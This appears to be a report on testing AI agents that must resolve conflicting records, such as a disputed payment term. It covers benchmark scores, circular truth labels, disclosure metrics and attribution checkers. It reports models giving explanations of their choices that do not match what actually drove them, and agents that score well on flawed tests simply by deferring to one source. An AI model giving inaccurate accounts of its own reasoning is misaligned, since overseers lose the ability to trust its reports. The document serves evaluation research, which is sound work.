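| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | 8.2 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | 13.8 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 | 96.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 100% |

Only the swap shows that Qwen3.8-27B ignored the histories and GPT-6 Sol always followed them. These models would have scored almost equally if they had been tested only on accuracy with the trusted record, or only asked which source was better.

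Zhang and colleagues don't call either choice correct when the conflict is unresolved. But if nothing else distinguishes the sources, and their histories are a fair guide, the better source's value has a 7/8 probability of being correct. In that case, an agent meant to maximize correct answers should switch every time, as GPT-6 Sol did.

A signal's effect can depend on the rest of the case. Whether reports came from separate original evidence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points in one arrangement of reports and by 0.7 points in another. The regression should therefore include interactions, which allow the weight of one signal to depend on another. The company should also not expect the weights to hold for very different tasks.

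Test results can also depend on how the prompt presents the evidence. Zhang and colleagues added text to the prompt but no new evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts raised the effect of swapping histories from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging the same facts as a ledger made little further difference, but adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect to 64.4 points. For Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout.

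Even irrelevant text of the same length changed some behaviour, cutting Qwen3.5-27B's sensitivity to text order from 41.8 to 16.0 points. A company testing a new instruction should therefore compare it with both filler text and the original prompt, and test the agent with the prompt it will use at work.

### Cases where the contract is wrong

An agent that always takes the contract's value would score about 95% on the test so far without checking anything. To catch this, the company can run the 16 cells again with a valid amendment in the archive that changes the term to the other value. An agent that always trusts the contract would then score zero, while one that looks for amendments can still be right.

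As in training, the second set should also include misfiled contracts and typing errors, or an agent could pass by learning to search for the word "amendment". The company should report results for the two sets separately, because a single average would depend on how many cases it put in each.

The company can also use a matched pair to test whether the empty "verified" label described earlier affects the agent's answer. Moving the label from one record to the other should not change that answer.

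### Where the truth labels come from

To score the agent's answers, a tester needs to know the true payment term, and some ways of deciding it are circular. If a benchmark treats the official source's value as the truth, an agent that always defers to that source gets a perfect score whether or not the value is correct.

Suppose the contract is right in 85% of conflicts. One agent always follows it. A second agent looks for amendments and is right 97% of the time. It errs only when it misses an amendment and gives the contract's value.

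| Agent | Score against the true terms | Score if the contract always counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the contract | 85% | 100% |
| Looks for amendments | 97% | 88% |

The worse agent ranked first when scored against the circular labels. Labels based on a majority of sources, such as those for stock prices in the deep web study, have the same flaw because they favour agents that side with the majority.

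*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models use the text they receive, and its score openly rewards deference to that text. In some items, the researchers replaced a true statement with a false one, such as that Barack Obama was born in France. A model earns 1 point for answering "France" and none for "Hawaii". This suits a test of whether models follow a supplied document, but it doesn't measure whether they can judge its reliability.

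There are better sources of labels, each with its own weaknesses:

| Origin of the label | For the payment term | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The designers generated every signing, amendment and typing error, so they know the current term | The cases may be too simple or contain accidental clues |
| Independent check | Someone confirms the term with the customer | It is slow, and the person checking may rely on the same database |
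| Source rank | The contract's value counts as right | It rewards deference whatever the truth |

Generated conflicts need checking too. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o insert conflicts into questions for one of their test sets, and people who checked 100 of the items found that 91% were as intended. Wang and colleagues warned that such items can contain artefacts of how they were made, and based their main conclusions on other data. Hagström and colleagues found that many methods for improving context use looked better on simple synthetic data than on more realistic data.

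A company can combine the first two kinds of label by running the full crossed test in a simulator and then checking the agent on real conflicts. If the company confirms 100 real terms with customers and the agent has 90 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%. That interval is too wide to rank similar agents, but it is narrow enough to show that a simulated score of 97% was too optimistic.

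### Measuring more than the answer

An agent can give the right payment term and still handle the conflict badly. The company can measure several other things from the agent's log and its reply:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Did it look up the origin? | Share of conflicts in which it opened the contract or entry log before answering |
| Did it credit the right source? | Share of its claims that appear in the record it cites |
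| Did it abstain when it should? | Abstention rate, separately for cases with and without enough evidence |
| Did it disclose the conflict? | Share of real conflicts it reported, and share of reported conflicts that were real |
| Did it leave the sources intact? | Number of unapproved changes between copies of the records saved before and after the run |

A matched pair of test cases can show whether an agent uses the entry log or only opens it. The two cases differ only in what the log contains. In one, the log shows that the clerk copied the term from the contract, and in the other, that the clerk entered a new term from a signed amendment. If the agent opens the log both times and gives the same answer, it has not used what it found.

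Tests should measure how often an agent abstains both when the evidence is sufficient and when it isn't, because an agent that never answers would get a perfect score on the cases without enough evidence. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) labels each conflict by whether a responsible reply should answer directly, explain the disagreement or abstain. *Era by Eon* marks every abstention as wrong, so it cannot show whether an agent was right to abstain.

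To test whether an agent discloses conflicts, *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) extracts the pairs of conflicting answers from a model's reply and compares them with the pairs in the documents. If the only conflict in the records is between 60 and 30, an agent that reports it but also reports a conflict between 30 and 45, a figure that appears in no record, has 100% recall and 50% precision. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) split a reply into individual claims and label each one against every document, which can reveal a claim that one document supports and another contradicts.

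The prompt also matters. *ConflictScore* includes one prompt that only asks for a report and another that tells the model to hedge and acknowledge conflicts. A company that wants to know whether its agent mentions conflicts unasked should use the first kind.

A test should score disclosure separately from correctness. *DRAGged into Conflicts* counts an answer as correct if it includes the right value, so a reply that listed both 60 and 30 could pass without choosing between them. The paper separately scores whether the reply handled the conflict in the way expected for its type.

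### Swapping the attribution

Suppose the agent replies that, according to the contract, the payment term is 30 days, but that figure comes from another record. A checker that pools all the records would miss the wrong attribution and accept the reply, because 30 appears in the database.

*ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for this kind of error, tested on medical agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The checker splits an answer into claims, finds the tool output most likely to support each claim, and checks whether the output supports it. It then compares that output with the source the answer names.

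To test the checker, the researchers used real tool outputs to write 50 answers, each with one swapped attribution. Some credited a fact from a patient's chart to the medical literature, and others did the reverse. The checker caught all 50. After automatic repair, none of the answers kept the wrong attribution, although in 11 of them a cautious reply replaced the unverified content.

These swaps were easy to catch because each answer had one explicit error, which confused two very different kinds of source. On other answers from the medical agents, the checker found the right source for 85.8% of 260 claims, but each claim had at most two possible sources, so guessing would have been right at least half the time. On a harder set with many similar sources, it found the right one for 50.3% of claims. When the set included a chart on the same topic from the wrong patient, or another wrong chart,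 it found the right one for 39.2%. A supplier's records would resemble the harder set, since the database and its copies are nearly identical.

On the first set of claims, the checker blocked 99.3% of those it should have blocked, but about a third of its blocks were mistakes.

This test measures only the checker. To test the agent, a company could swap the values in the contract and the database and see whether the agent's citations move with the values. Even a correct citation shows only that the record contains the value, because the agent may have chosen 60 for another reason and then found a record to cite.

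### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

An agent's explanation of which signal it followed may be wrong, even though asking for one is the easiest test. Freedman and Toni also had their models name the attribute that mattered most to each choice, and the answer matched the most influential attribute in the fitted regression only 61.0% of the time.

The regression could have been wrong, so the researchers tested both the attribute it identified and the one the model named. In 314 cases where the two differed, removing the regression's attribute changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. Some disagreements arose because two attributes mattered almost equally. The model named a different attribute from the regression in 11.0% of cases where the regression ranked one attribute clearly first, and in 42.0% of cases where the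 top two were closest.

Longer reasoning can have the same problem. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models documents that contradicted their knowledge, and found 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two prompts. The reasoning behind the opposite answers had an average similarity of 0.784 (identical texts score 1), barely below the 0.817 for pairs with the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer, although some models had very few such pairs.

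A model may also mention a problem and then disregard it. In the retention example from Pradhan and Goley, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible statistic in 15.4% of its reasoning traces, and in 65% of those it still endorsed the source. An auditor who searched the traces for scepticism would count those endorsements as successes.

However, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that the attributes shopping agents mentioned in their reasoning matched well with those that affected their choices. The comparison was preliminary and looked at overall patterns, so individual explanations could still have been wrong.

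An explanation is more useful when stated as a prediction. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. One possible explanation was that the names of two parameters, "max" and "min", caused the error. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, which supports the explanation.

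They also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity could replace such experiments. An AI predictor was no better at judging which edits would change a model's behaviour when it had any of these tools than when it read the transcript alone.

The same approach works for the payment term. If the agent says it chose 60 because both parties signed the contract, the company can move the signatures to a document that gives 30 and run the case again. If the agent still answers 60, the signatures were probably not the reason.
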